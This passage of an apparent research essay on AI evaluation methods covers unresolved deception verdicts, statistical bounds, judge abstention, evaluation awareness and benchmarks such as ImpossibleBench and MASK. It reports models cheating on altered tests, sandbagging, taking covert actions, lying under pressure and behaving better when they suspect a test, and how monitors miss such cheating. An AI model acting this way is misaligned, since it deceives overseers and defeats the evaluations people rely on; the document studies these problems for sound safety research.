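where *a* and *b* are the deception rates among the first and second model's unresolved transcripts. If *b* equals the second model's resolved rate of 11.1%, then *a* would have to be 30.6%, or about 12 of the 40. Trialists call this a two-way tipping-point analysis. The evoke and evoke+ trials of an Alzheimer's treatment used it, according to *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease*.

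### Judging whether the gap is plausible

Other evidence can make a fivefold gap in the odds more or less believable.

One way to judge whether a hidden difference is plausible is to compare it with the differences the evaluator can see. In the questionnaire example, visible differences between patients who responded and those who didn't were about 4 to 6 points. A hidden difference of 7.2 points was slightly larger, and *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* describes it as possibly at the boundary of what is clinically plausible. In the deception test, the rate was 1% among short transcripts and 15% among resolved long ones. A fourfold difference between resolved and unresolved transcripts is hard to dismiss when length alone is associated with a fifteenfold one.

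The evaluator can also calculate *k* by comparing how often deceptive and honest transcripts go unresolved. At the tipping point, 10 of the 20 deceptive transcripts are unresolved, so the odds that a deceptive transcript goes unresolved are 10 to 10. For an honest transcript, the odds are 30 to 150. The first odds are five times the second, which gives the same *k*. This form is easier to compare with other evidence. In the FBI's study of firearms examiners, the odds of an inconclusive finding were about seven times as high for bullets from different guns as for bullets from the same gun. Examining bullets is very different from evaluating transcripts, but the study shows that a fivefold gap can arise in practice.

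Better still, the evaluator could mix in transcripts that are known to be deceptive and see how many the reviewers resolve. If the reviewers resolved 75% of the planted lies and found 10 lies in the test, the evaluator would estimate that the test contained about 13, a rate of 6.7%. The planted lies would have to be as hard to recognise as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange.

Finally, the evaluator can ask people who understand how the verdicts went missing. *Development of a practical approach to expert elicitation for randomised controlled trials* describes this approach in a surgical trial in which some patients didn't complete a quality-of-life questionnaire. The researchers needed experts to estimate how quality of life would differ between patients who completed it and patients of similar age, sex and initial illness who didn't. Researchers can record an expert's view as a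 most likely difference and a standard deviation for each treatment. For the deception test, the evaluator might ask, "Of 100 resolved transcripts like this one, 15 were deceptive. How many would you expect in 100 unresolved transcripts of the same length and topic?"

*Sensitivity Analysis for Not-at-Random Missing Data in Trial-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* describes an alternative, which is to work out the tipping point first and then ask experts whether it is plausible. This is quicker, but experts who know which answer would fail the model might be influenced by it, especially if they work for the developer. It seems safer to write down a plausible range for *k* before anyone sees the results.

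The National Research Council wants every clinical trial to report how its findings depend on assumptions about missing data, but admits there is no agreed way to draw one conclusion from such an analysis. Researchers could report the lowest and highest results over the plausible values of *k*. That range would be 6.25% to 8.3% if *k* is between 1 and 3, and 6.25% to 13% if *k* is between 1 and 10. They could also report the tipping point and call the result equivocal if that value is plausible. Or they could average the results over the values of *k*, weighting each by how likely that value seems.

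Averaging is risky when there is a pass mark. If experts think that 1, 3, 5 and 10 are equally likely values of *k*, the average rate is 9.4%, which is a pass even though the model fails at two of the four values.

### Language-model measurements as a constraint

A language model can help narrow the range even if its verdicts are biased. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) studies customer ratings, which are often missing because customers' satisfaction affects whether they leave one. The company usually still has the conversation, so a language model can read it and produce a measurement, such as whether the problem was solved.

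The method's main assumption is that, among customers who would give the same rating, the measurement is unrelated to whether they actually gave it. The researchers can also hold recorded customer characteristics fixed. Statisticians call such a measurement a *shadow variable*. This one is *weak* because it doesn't have to contain enough information to determine the answer. It can be biased or even pure noise, although pure noise doesn't narrow the range.

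Suppose the company guesses how many of the silent customers would have given each rating from 1 to 5. The rated conversations show how often the language model marks a conversation "solved" at each rating, so the company can predict how many of the silent customers' conversations the model should have marked "solved" if the guess were right. It compares this prediction with the actual number and rules out any guess that doesn't match. The range runs from the lowest to the highest average rating among the remaining guesses. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds both ends.

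Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong tested this on 3,300 Chinese customer-service conversations from the online retailer JD.com. People had rated all of them from 1 to 5, so the researchers knew the true average. To create missing ratings, they had language models play customers with different personalities and state how likely they were to leave a rating. They then had three language models each produce 12 kinds of measurement. These included overall scores and judgments of only whether the problem was solved, made from the point of view of the particular customer, a typical customer or a neutral auditor.

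Without the measurements, the range for the average rating was 2.05 points wide, about half of the four-point scale, which means about half the ratings were missing. With them, the average width fell by about 89%, to 0.23. The middle of the range was 0.06 from the true average, closer than the estimate from any standard method the researchers tried. Yes-or-no questions gave the narrowest ranges, averaging 0.16 wide.

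These results are impressive, but the test was partly simulated. The conversations and ratings came from people, while language models decided which ratings would go missing. Among conversations with the same true rating, the chance of leaving a rating differed by less than 0.045 between measurement values, so the main assumption was close to true. It may not hold as well for real customers. The midpoint may also be less accurate in other cases. In a separate simulation by the same researchers, the range was 3.893 to 4.132, and the true average was 3.900, near the bottom of the range.

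The method has a more serious problem on the deception test because it applies the judge's error rates on resolved transcripts to the unresolved ones. There are only two possible verdicts, so if the judge can distinguish them at all, only one guess fits. Suppose the judge flags 8 of the 10 known deceptive transcripts, 15 of the 150 honest ones and 10 of the 40 unresolved ones. The method, which here is the Rogan–Gladen correction, then estimates that 9.3% of all 200 transcripts are deceptive. But the error rates it uses are a poor guide to the unresolved transcripts, because a transcript usually goes unresolved when it is hard to read, whereas a missing customer rating doesn't make a conversation any harder to read.

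Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong provide a way to relax the assumption. The evaluator limits how much the odds of going unresolved can depend on the judge's flag among transcripts with the same true verdict. If the odds for flagged and unflagged transcripts can each differ from the average for that verdict by a factor of up to 1.5, the range is 7.8% to 10.8%. With a factor of 2, it is 6.4% to 12.3%. Both ranges include the 10% limit, and neither accounts for the sampling error from having only 10 known deceptive transcripts.

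### Ranges for items with no right answer

Worst-case bounds mean something different for indeterminate items than for hidden ones. In an earlier section, the evaluator classed 25 of the 40 transcripts as hidden and 15 as indeterminate. The hidden transcripts account for 12.5 points of the 20-point range, and a good enough investigation could remove all of those points. The other 7.5 points depend on the rule for scoring the indeterminate transcripts, and no investigation can reduce them. Publishing only "5% to 25%" would not show readers how much of the range further investigation could remove.

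Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, propose bounds for this case. They count every ambiguous text as 0 for the lower bound and 1 for the upper. They first estimate the share of ambiguous texts from how often language models disagree, because people can't check every text in a large collection. They then correct this estimate using a random sample that people have checked. Suppose the language models disagree on 15% of 1,000 transcripts. In a random sample of 100, they disagree on 14, but people find 18 ambiguous. The estimated ambiguous share is 15% + (18% − 14%) = 19%, so the range is 19 percentage points wide.

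Some evidence suggests that disagreement between models helps identify ambiguous transcripts. Nakamura and colleagues repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 language models and three human coders, who were the authors. The models disagreed more on the texts that divided the people, and clearer instructions reduced disagreement among both the people and the more capable models. But models with similar training could agree on an ambiguous transcript. Treating it as clear would make the range too narrow, whereas treating a clear transcript as ambiguous only makes the range wider. Nakamura and colleagues therefore advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever a second reading is defensible, though they accept that the range may be uninformative if many texts are ambiguous.

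### Are the ranges too wide to use?

This complaint is older than the formal theory. In 1954 the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested allowing for the worst case when people don't answer a survey. According to Manski, by 1977 Cochran thought the resulting errors were too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes a similar complaint about worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect, which often include zero.

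Manski replies that a wide range accurately describes what the data and the credible assumptions can support. An evaluator who reports 6.25% instead has the same 160 verdicts plus an assumption that few people would defend if it were stated openly. Manski calls this temptation "the lure of incredible certitude". Weak assumptions also help people who disagree. A developer and its critics may never agree on why the 40 verdicts are missing, but both can accept that the rate is between 5% and 25%, and then argue about a specific cap.

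This argument is a good reason not to report 6.25% alone, but a less convincing reason to stop at 5% to 25%, because the upper end requires all 40 unresolved transcripts to be deceptive, and perhaps nobody believes that. The National Research Council would give such extreme assumptions little weight. Manski doesn't recommend stopping there either, and much of the research since 1989 has studied assumptions between the two extremes, which give a narrower range. Deciding what to do when even that range includes the pass mark is a separate problem.

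The acceptable width of a range also depends on the test. In the earlier sabotage example, 10 of 1,000 runs are unresolved and the worst-case range is 0.1% to 1.1%, so the model passes a 2% limit whatever those 10 runs contain. In the deception test, the range is 20 points wide and the known deceptive transcripts already put the score within 5 points of the limit, so the unresolved transcripts could put it over.

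Reporting only a range can also hide things the evaluator knows. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) makes this criticism of research on treatment effects, where two datasets can give the same bounds even though only one contains clear evidence that the treatment works for some group. It recommends reporting the estimate for that group along with the bounds. In the version of the deception test with short and long transcripts, the evaluator resolved every short transcript, so the rate is exactly 1% for short transcripts and between 9% and 49% for long ones. Someone who plans to use the model only for short exchanges would learn much more from the 1% than from an overall range of 5% to 25%.

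## Letting the scorer or the evaluator abstain

The remaining treatment is abstention, which a judge can use on a single item and an evaluator on a whole test.

### When a judge should decline

The theory comes from pattern recognition, where a machine that classifies images can set the doubtful ones aside. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, showed that the best rule compares two costs. Let an error cost 1 and an abstention cost *d*, and let *p* be the probability that the judge's preferred verdict is right. Giving that verdict costs 1 − *p* on average, so the judge should abstain whenever

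1 − *p* > *d*.

If an abstention costs a tenth of an error, the judge should give a verdict only when it is at least 90% sure.

Researchers now call this *selective prediction*. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a selective scorer by its coverage and its *selective risk*, the share of its verdicts that are wrong. Lowering the confidence required for a verdict raises the scorer's coverage and usually its risk. A *risk–coverage curve* plots one against the other.

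Suppose an evaluator tests a judge on 100 items with known correct verdicts. The judge makes 15 errors if it has to mark all 100, 6 if it marks only the 80 it is most confident about, and 2 if it marks only the 60 it is most confident about.

| Items marked | Errors | Selective risk | Total cost if *d* = 0.1 | If *d* = 0.3 | If *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 |
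| 80 | 6 | 7.5% | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 6 | 14 | 22 |

The best of these three options depends on *d*, the penalty for an abstention. Under Chow's rule, the judge should abstain on an item when its chance of being wrong is greater than *d*. The judge is wrong on 9 of the 20 items it is least sure of (45%) and on 4 of the next 20 (20%). It should therefore skip both groups when *d* is 0.1, skip only the first group when *d* is 0.3, and mark every item when *d* is 0.5.

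The curve falls only because this judge is right more often when it is more confident. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, each group of 20 would contain about 3 errors, and the risk would stay near 15% at any coverage.

The two kinds of error are rarely equally bad. Suppose the penalty is 10 for missing a deceptive transcript, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for abstaining. To minimize the expected penalty, the judge should label a transcript honest only if the probability of deception is at most 5%, label it deceptive if the probability is at least 50%, and abstain in between.

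El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied a scorer that makes no errors on the items it marks. It gives a verdict only when every classification rule that fits its training examples would give the same one. The guarantee holds only if the training labels contain no mistakes and the correct rule is among those considered, and neither is a safe assumption for verdicts about intent.

### Passing doubtful items to people

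Abstention is most useful when someone else can take over the item. In the example, people who read the 40 items the judge was least sure of could correct 13 of its 15 errors. If they read 40 random items, they would find only about 6.

An evaluator who chooses a confidence threshold on labelled items needs to know what error rate to expect on new ones. Two errors in 60 items is a rate of 3.3%, but the 95% upper limit for the true rate is about 10%. Lowering that limit to 5% at the same observed rate would take about 600 items, with 20 errors. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best one also makes the observed rate an underestimate.

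Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) dealt with both problems in *Trust or Escalate*. The evaluator chooses a target, such as agreement between the judge and people on at least 90% of the items the judge marks, and collects human labels for a calibration set. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold and lowers it step by step, calculating an upper limit for the rate of disagreement each time. It stops before that limit exceeds 10%. Because the order of the steps is fixed in advance, the final threshold meets the target with a known probability, such as 95%.

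They measured the judge's confidence by having it imitate several human raters and checking how often the imitations agreed. They also arranged judges in a cascade, so that a cheap model marks the items where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a stronger model. On part of Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with people when it had to mark every item. The cascade guaranteed more than 80% agreement while marking almost 80% of the items.

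The guarantee covers agreement with human labels, so it is only as good as those labels. It also assumes that new items resemble the calibration set. In the deception test, people labeled only the transcripts they could resolve, so a threshold set on those transcripts guarantees nothing about the other 40. Finally, the guarantee applies to the average over all the judge's verdicts. If 3% of the items are deceptive, a judge that calls everything honest agrees with people 97% of the time but finds no deception.

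Anthropic used a simpler kind of escalation when it looked for sandbagging by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests. A researcher then reviewed its responses wherever it had given a score above zero for sandbagging, or at least 3 out of 10 for concerning behaviour, and found no explicit sandbagging. This procedure sends people the transcripts that look suspicious rather than those with uncertain grades, so it can't show how much the grader missed. Anthropic accepts that it could easily have missed subtle sandbagging that the model never put into words.

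### The items nobody marked

A low selective risk doesn't measure how the judge would have done on the items it skipped. The judge in the example had an error rate of 3.3% on the 60 items it scored, and an evaluator without known labels for the other 40 would see only that figure. The labels show that the judge would have been wrong on 13 of those 40, or 32.5%, almost ten times its error rate on the items it scored.

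The score for the whole set is just as uncertain. Suppose 3 of the 60 marked items are deceptive. The evaluator still has to choose a treatment for the other 40:

- Exclusion gives 3/60, or 5%.
- Worst-case bounds give 3% to 43%.
- If people read a random 20 of the 40 and find 5 deceptive, the estimate is 10 among the 40, or 13% overall.

Abstention helps keep individual verdicts accurate, but it can't by itself produce a score for the whole set. A report also has to give coverage alongside the error rate, because any judge whose confidence is informative can lower its error rate on the items it answers by answering fewer of them, just as firearms examiners could by calling more comparisons inconclusive. A refusal triggered by a judge's safety training is different, since it may have little to do with how likely the judge is to be wrong.

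### When the model knows it is in a test

An evaluator may have a sound verdict on every transcript and still doubt the test as a whole. If the model behaved well because it recognised the test, 200 transcripts in which it was honest are weak evidence of what it will do after release.

Researchers measure evaluation awareness mainly by counting how often a model mentions being tested, asking it whether a conversation is a test, or looking for signs of recognition in its internal activity. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that a model that answers "yes" when asked afterwards may not have thought about being tested while doing the task.

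Souly and colleagues used the first two methods in their study of research sabotage. They counted any mention of a possible test, even a hypothetical one.

| Model | Mentions a possible test, without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release version) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 never mentioned one, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so its zero isn't comparable. Mentioning the possibility also doesn't mean the model acted on it. Models often raised it and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real.

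The researchers then separated suspicion caused by the environment, such as fake-looking files or an implausible user, from suspicion caused by the task itself. To test the environment, they had a language model summarise the tasks in real coding sessions by AISI staff, then ran the same tasks through their simulator. When models saw a real and a simulated session side by side, most did worse than chance at picking the simulated one, and the best was right 62% of the time. The simulator was therefore fairly convincing, but models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from ordinary work, often because the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes.

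Better simulation may not remove a model's suspicion when the task itself causes it, and removing that suspicion may not always be right. Souly and colleagues argue that if the same tasks occur in real use, a model would suspect a test there too, so its behaviour in the test would still be representative. This argument is sound for common tasks, but it doesn't cover situations that no model has yet faced in real use, which many alignment evaluations test.

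### Does suspicion change what models do?

Thoughts about being tested sometimes change a model's behaviour, but the direction varies. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* lists conflicting results. In one experiment it cites, adding or removing these thoughts changed how often models took covert actions. In another, on openly available reasoning models, the same kind of change had at most small effects on their answers. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, reports that in the first experiment covert behaviour rose when the researchers deleted the suspicious reasoning and fell when they inserted it.

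In November 2026, the LessWrong user peralice ran a quick experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, that put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that invited cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one obvious trap, and peralice calls it very tentative.

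OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). They compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the rate in opposite directions.

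A model that recognizes a test but guesses its purpose wrong may fail, even if it would have behaved well in real use. An evaluator therefore can't assume that test awareness always inflates a model's score.

### Why dropping the suspicious runs can mislead

Dropping every run in which the model says it might be in a test, and scoring only the rest, has the same problem as other forms of exclusion, because the runs it removes aren't a random sample.

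Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 scenarios, half ordinary and half extreme. A model that doesn't suspect a test deceives the user in 2% of the ordinary scenarios and 20% of the extreme ones, so the rate the evaluator wants to measure is 11%. The model never deceives when it suspects a test. It says it suspects one in 100 ordinary scenarios and 300 extreme ones. That leaves 400 ordinary scenarios with 8 deceptions and 200 extreme scenarios with 40.

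| Method | If the model voices every suspicion | If it also has unvoiced suspicions in half of the remaining extreme runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all 1,000 runs | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Drop the runs with voiced suspicion | 8% | 4.7% |
| Drop them, then give both kinds of scenario equal weight | 11% | 6% |

Dropping the suspicious runs improves the estimate here but leaves it too low, because most of the removed runs are extreme. With a 10% limit, the model would wrongly pass. Reweighting fixes this only if the model writes down every suspicion. In the last column, the model was suspicious in 100 of the remaining extreme runs but didn't write it down, so no method based on what it wrote can recover the true rate.

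The model's own plans can also cause the bias. A model that is considering deception has a particular reason to wonder whether anyone is watching. If it then writes "this may be a test" and the evaluator drops the run, the evaluator loses one of the cases they were looking for.

*Value Leakage* (2026) studied how language models' own values bias their answers, and found somewhat less bias in runs where the model mentioned being tested. Dropping those runs would therefore raise the measured bias. Adding a note that the prompt was a test greatly reduced the bias, which suggests that most of the models weren't already treating it as a test.

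Evaluators can drop suspicious runs without meaning to. In the sabotage study, Souly and colleagues saw less suspicion in the last branch of each conversation, partly because the language model running the scenarios had rewound past earlier signs of it. They add that this model might be finding branches where it misses the suspicion rather than branches that have none, though they expect the effect to be minor for now.

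### Suspicion that a model doesn't voice

AISI tested Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days before its release. Anthropic included the findings in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks.

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks the evaluation out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
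| Recognises a single evaluation when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Of the three models, Opus 4.6 was the best at recognising tests but mentioned them least. An evaluator who looked only at the first row would have concluded that the problem was going away. The rates in that row also depend heavily on the test, since Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned testing more than twice as often in the earlier study.

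Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the difference between recognising a test and saying so in six openly available models. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described real use or an evaluation, and averaged the difference in each model's internal activity between the two versions. A probe can then score any new prompt along the direction of that average difference. At each model's best layer, the probe ranked prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK as more test-like than real users' prompts more than 70% of the time, where chance is 50%.

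A judge read 3,000 responses to MASK prompts from each model and found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of them. The probe didn't predict which responses would mention testing. Its correlation with the judge's ratings stayed below 0.19 for every model and layer, which for most models was no better than a random direction. But in three of the four models, pushing internal activity towards the "evaluation" end raised mentions of testing by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. The fourth gave irregular results and many empty responses.

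The low correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. All the prompts in that comparison came from one benchmark, and almost all the responses scored zero, so there was little variation to correlate. The judge also had instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. But the results support the narrower point that a model's silence about being tested isn't good evidence that it failed to recognise the test.

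Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Opus 4.6. It trained a copy of the model to describe the original's internal activity in words, then used the copy on a contrived scenario in which the model could commit blackmail. The descriptions very often referred to being tested, even when the model never mentioned it in the transcript. Anthropic counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of 50 sampled points suggested it, which may overstate the rate.

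Anthropic also suppressed the internal patterns linked to the model's awareness of being tested. Suppressing one of the four patterns moderately increased misaligned behaviour in its automated audits, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse. Misaligned behaviour stayed near zero in the blackmail scenario and two similar tests. The increase doesn't prove that the model had been behaving well just for the test. Wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder this with real users.

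### Apollo's decision on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and similar behaviour, also had early access to two versions of Opus 4.6, which it received on 24 and 26 January 2026. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model's outputs often included statements that it was in a test. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. According to the statement it co-wrote for the February system card, the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

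The likelihood ratio explains this decision. Suppose an aligned model would always give a clean result. A misaligned one would recognise the tests and behave well throughout with probability *q*, and otherwise Apollo would catch it. A clean result then multiplies the odds of misalignment by *q*, the likelihood ratio. If the probability of misalignment starts at 10% (odds of 1 to 9), a clean result lowers it to about 1% when *q* is 0.1, but only to about 9% when *q* is 0.9. A model's frequent remarks about being tested are a reason to think *q* is high.

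AISI had the same worry but still reported that it had found no sabotage by Opus 4.6, with a warning that the model's awareness of being tested complicated the result. The two organisations used different scenarios, and AISI's drew far fewer remarks about testing. But AISI's figures show that the model could recognise many of AISI's simulations, so the low rate of remarks is not very reassuring. Apollo's abstention seems the more careful reading of a clean result, while AISI's report gives readers more information.

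A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines a bad result less than a good one. According to the LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo tested Meta's Muse Spark and saw the highest rate of remarks about being tested that it had ever seen. The model named Apollo in its reasoning and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", but it still took covert actions and sandbagged to preserve its deployment. An evaluator can report that behavior, though the result is still open to question, because a model that thinks a scenario is fictional may do things in it that it wouldn't do elsewhere.

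### How later system cards handle the problem

Developers sometimes abstain too. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic chose not to report full results from three extreme scenarios. The model had often said it was being tested, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real behaviour. That judgement is reasonable, but a developer has an interest in which results appear, and readers can't check the judgement without seeing the results. METR avoided this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol by publishing its estimates while rejecting them as measurements of capability.

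Anthropic later introduced more detailed measurements of awareness in its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, which describes rates of awareness as significant and awareness as "not always verbalized". Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness may be more common than the company believes.

For Mythos 5.2, released in November, an investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of being evaluated was connected to a concrete choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect that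 awareness had on the model's behaviour.

The complaint is fair, because readers need to know how awareness affects the scored behaviour to correct the score. If they treated that 43% as unresolved, the worst-case bounds for any rate of bad behaviour in the audit would be 43 percentage points wide. If awareness had no effect, they could use the published rate as it stands. They can't tell from the 43% alone which case is closer to the truth. Hsu and Arnesen's method gets closer to an answer by comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in real use, and OpenAI has started to track that difference directly.

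### Is an abstention treated as a non-event?

Critics of the Opus 4.6 system card objected that it presented Apollo's abstention as a procedural detail when it should have been treated as a warning. Anthropic released the model without the assessment, so in practice the abstention had the same consequence as a clean result.

Some of this is unfair. Anthropic published Apollo's reasons in wording that Apollo endorsed, said plainly that the testing was inconclusive, and had other evidence, including AISI's tests and Anthropic's own experiments on suppressing awareness. If that evidence justified release before Apollo began, Apollo's inconclusive test didn't weaken it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, though not negligible.

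But Apollo's reason for abstaining was informative even if its results weren't. A model that recognises one organisation's test scenarios may well recognise another's, so high awareness in Apollo's tests should have lowered confidence in every similar test, including Anthropic's. METR's review, which recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply, supports this part of the criticism. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR rated the claim that Opus 4.6 cannot hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain", partly because artificial traps are less informative when a model can recognise them.

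If a fail can delay a release while a pass and an abstention both let it go ahead, a developer also has little reason to give outside testers the time they need to get a conclusive result. Apollo abstained partly because better experiments would have taken too long.

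## Leaving fewer items unresolved

An evaluator can try to have fewer unresolved items instead of arguing about how to treat them. Before the test, the evaluator can choose tasks on which the result itself shows what the model did. Afterwards, they can go back to the transcripts that still have no verdict.

### Tasks that nobody can solve honestly

When a model passes a programming test, the evaluator may not know whether it wrote a working program or found a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this doubt by making honest success impossible. It takes tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of bugs in real software projects, and changes the automatic tests to contradict the written task. For example, one task asks for a function that counts certain whole numbers in a range. The right answer for one range is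 2, but the altered test requires 3. In a second version of each task, the tests require both the right answer and a wrong one. A program can pass only by departing from the written description, and the instructions tell models to follow that description and to stop if a test contradicts it.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests, and some turned out to be possible to pass. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran each test against the known correct fix and the unrepaired program, and discarded any test that either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the tests with one changed answer and 3.4% of the contradictory ones. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions to check against, so a pass there is slightly weaker evidence that a model cheated.

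GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of the contradictory ones, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed answer. These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loosely worded prompt and 1% under the strictest prompt. On contradictory SWE-bench tasks, letting it hand the problem to a human cut its pass rate from 54% to 9%.

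A pass shows that the model broke the rule, but not whether it meant to. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 was asked to stop a program from relying on outdated setting names, but it kept giving them priority for the sake of "backward compatibility", which happened to satisfy the altered test. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had made up the excuse or misread the task. A failure is less informative, since the model may have tried to cheat without succeeding.

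Impossible tasks are also useful for checking monitors, because every pass on one is known to be cheating, however well disguised. AISI, by contrast, checked its monitor against cheating that people had already found. Language-model monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the longer SWE-bench tasks. If a monitor flags 10% of runs and raises no false alarms, the true rate of cheating is 11% to 12% if the monitor is as sensitive as those on LiveCodeBench, and 15% to 24% if it is as sensitive as those on SWE-bench.

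### Establishing the model's belief separately

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to do something similar for lying. MASK, the source of the White House prompt discussed earlier, has 1,500 examples, most of which pair a prompt that pressures the model to say something false with neutral questions about the same fact. The researchers ask the neutral question three times. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions to check whether the answers are consistent. A judge then converts each reply into a value, such as "above 5%", and a program compares the value given under pressure with the value given in response to the neutral questions. The reply under pressure counts as a lie if the two values differ. The researchers had found that the judge was unreliable when it compared the replies directly.

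MASK records "no belief" when a model's answers to neutral prompts are inconsistent, and an evasion when the model dodges the question under pressure. Neither counts as a lie, but both stay in the denominator, which makes models that know very little look more honest than they are.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evasive or no belief | Lies as a share of honest and lying replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
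| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% |

On the published measure, the tiny Llama model lies half as often as Claude, but among replies that took a position, it lies more often. The last column isn't a better score, because it also excludes evasive replies, which can be correctly scored as not lying. Ren and colleagues ran a more sensible check by dropping only the examples where a model had no belief. Models trained with more computing power still tended to be less honest, but the correlation was weaker. On a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten runs, the correlation disappeared.

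Whether "no belief" should count as "no lie" depends on why the model's answers were inconsistent. MASK defines lying as stating something other than what one believes, so a model that really has no belief can't lie, and scoring the item as "no lie" involves no guesswork. But if the model had a belief that the questions failed to bring out, the item's true result is hidden, and scoring it as "no lie" is an imputation.

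The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model that guesses at random between two options will give three matching answers a quarter of the time. The two indirect questions cut this to one in sixteen, since two more independent guesses would both fit a quarter of the time.

The automatic verdict agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples, so roughly one verdict in seven is doubtful. The researchers also assume, without testing this, that the scenarios supply the intent to mislead, which leaves MASK open to the earlier objections about roleplay.

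In the deception test, an evaluator could ask the model for every figure in a neutral conversation before running the 200 scenarios, and replace any scenario where the model doesn't answer consistently. A false figure in a scenario would then contradict a belief already on record. This might have resolved many of the 25 hidden transcripts.

### The price of clear labels

In *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues applied much stricter filters. They trained probes to recognise statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its intent. The training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts. In most of them the truth is in the conversation or is common knowledge, so the label doesn't depend on which model is speaking. They then tested the probes on lies that nobody could recognise from the transcript alone.

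One test used multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers kept a question only if the model picked the same letter in all 10 neutral runs. They then gave it a hint pointing to another answer, and labelled the reply deceptive if the model switched. They ran each hinted question up to 16 times to get one honest and one deceptive reply, which left 197 to 601 questions per model.

Ten matching answers are much stronger evidence of a belief than three. If a model gives its most common answer with probability *p*, it gives that answer in all *n* runs with probability *pⁿ*.

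| Probability of the favourite answer | Kept after 3 runs | Kept after 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 34% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.1% |

The second test used 90 politically sensitive questions that models developed in China are known to answer falsely. A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to contain a falsehood. The researchers treated scores above 90 as deceptive and scores below 10 as truthful, and excluded the rest. Given one deceptive and one truthful answer, all four kinds of probe ranked the deceptive one higher at least 98% of the time on every model except the smallest.

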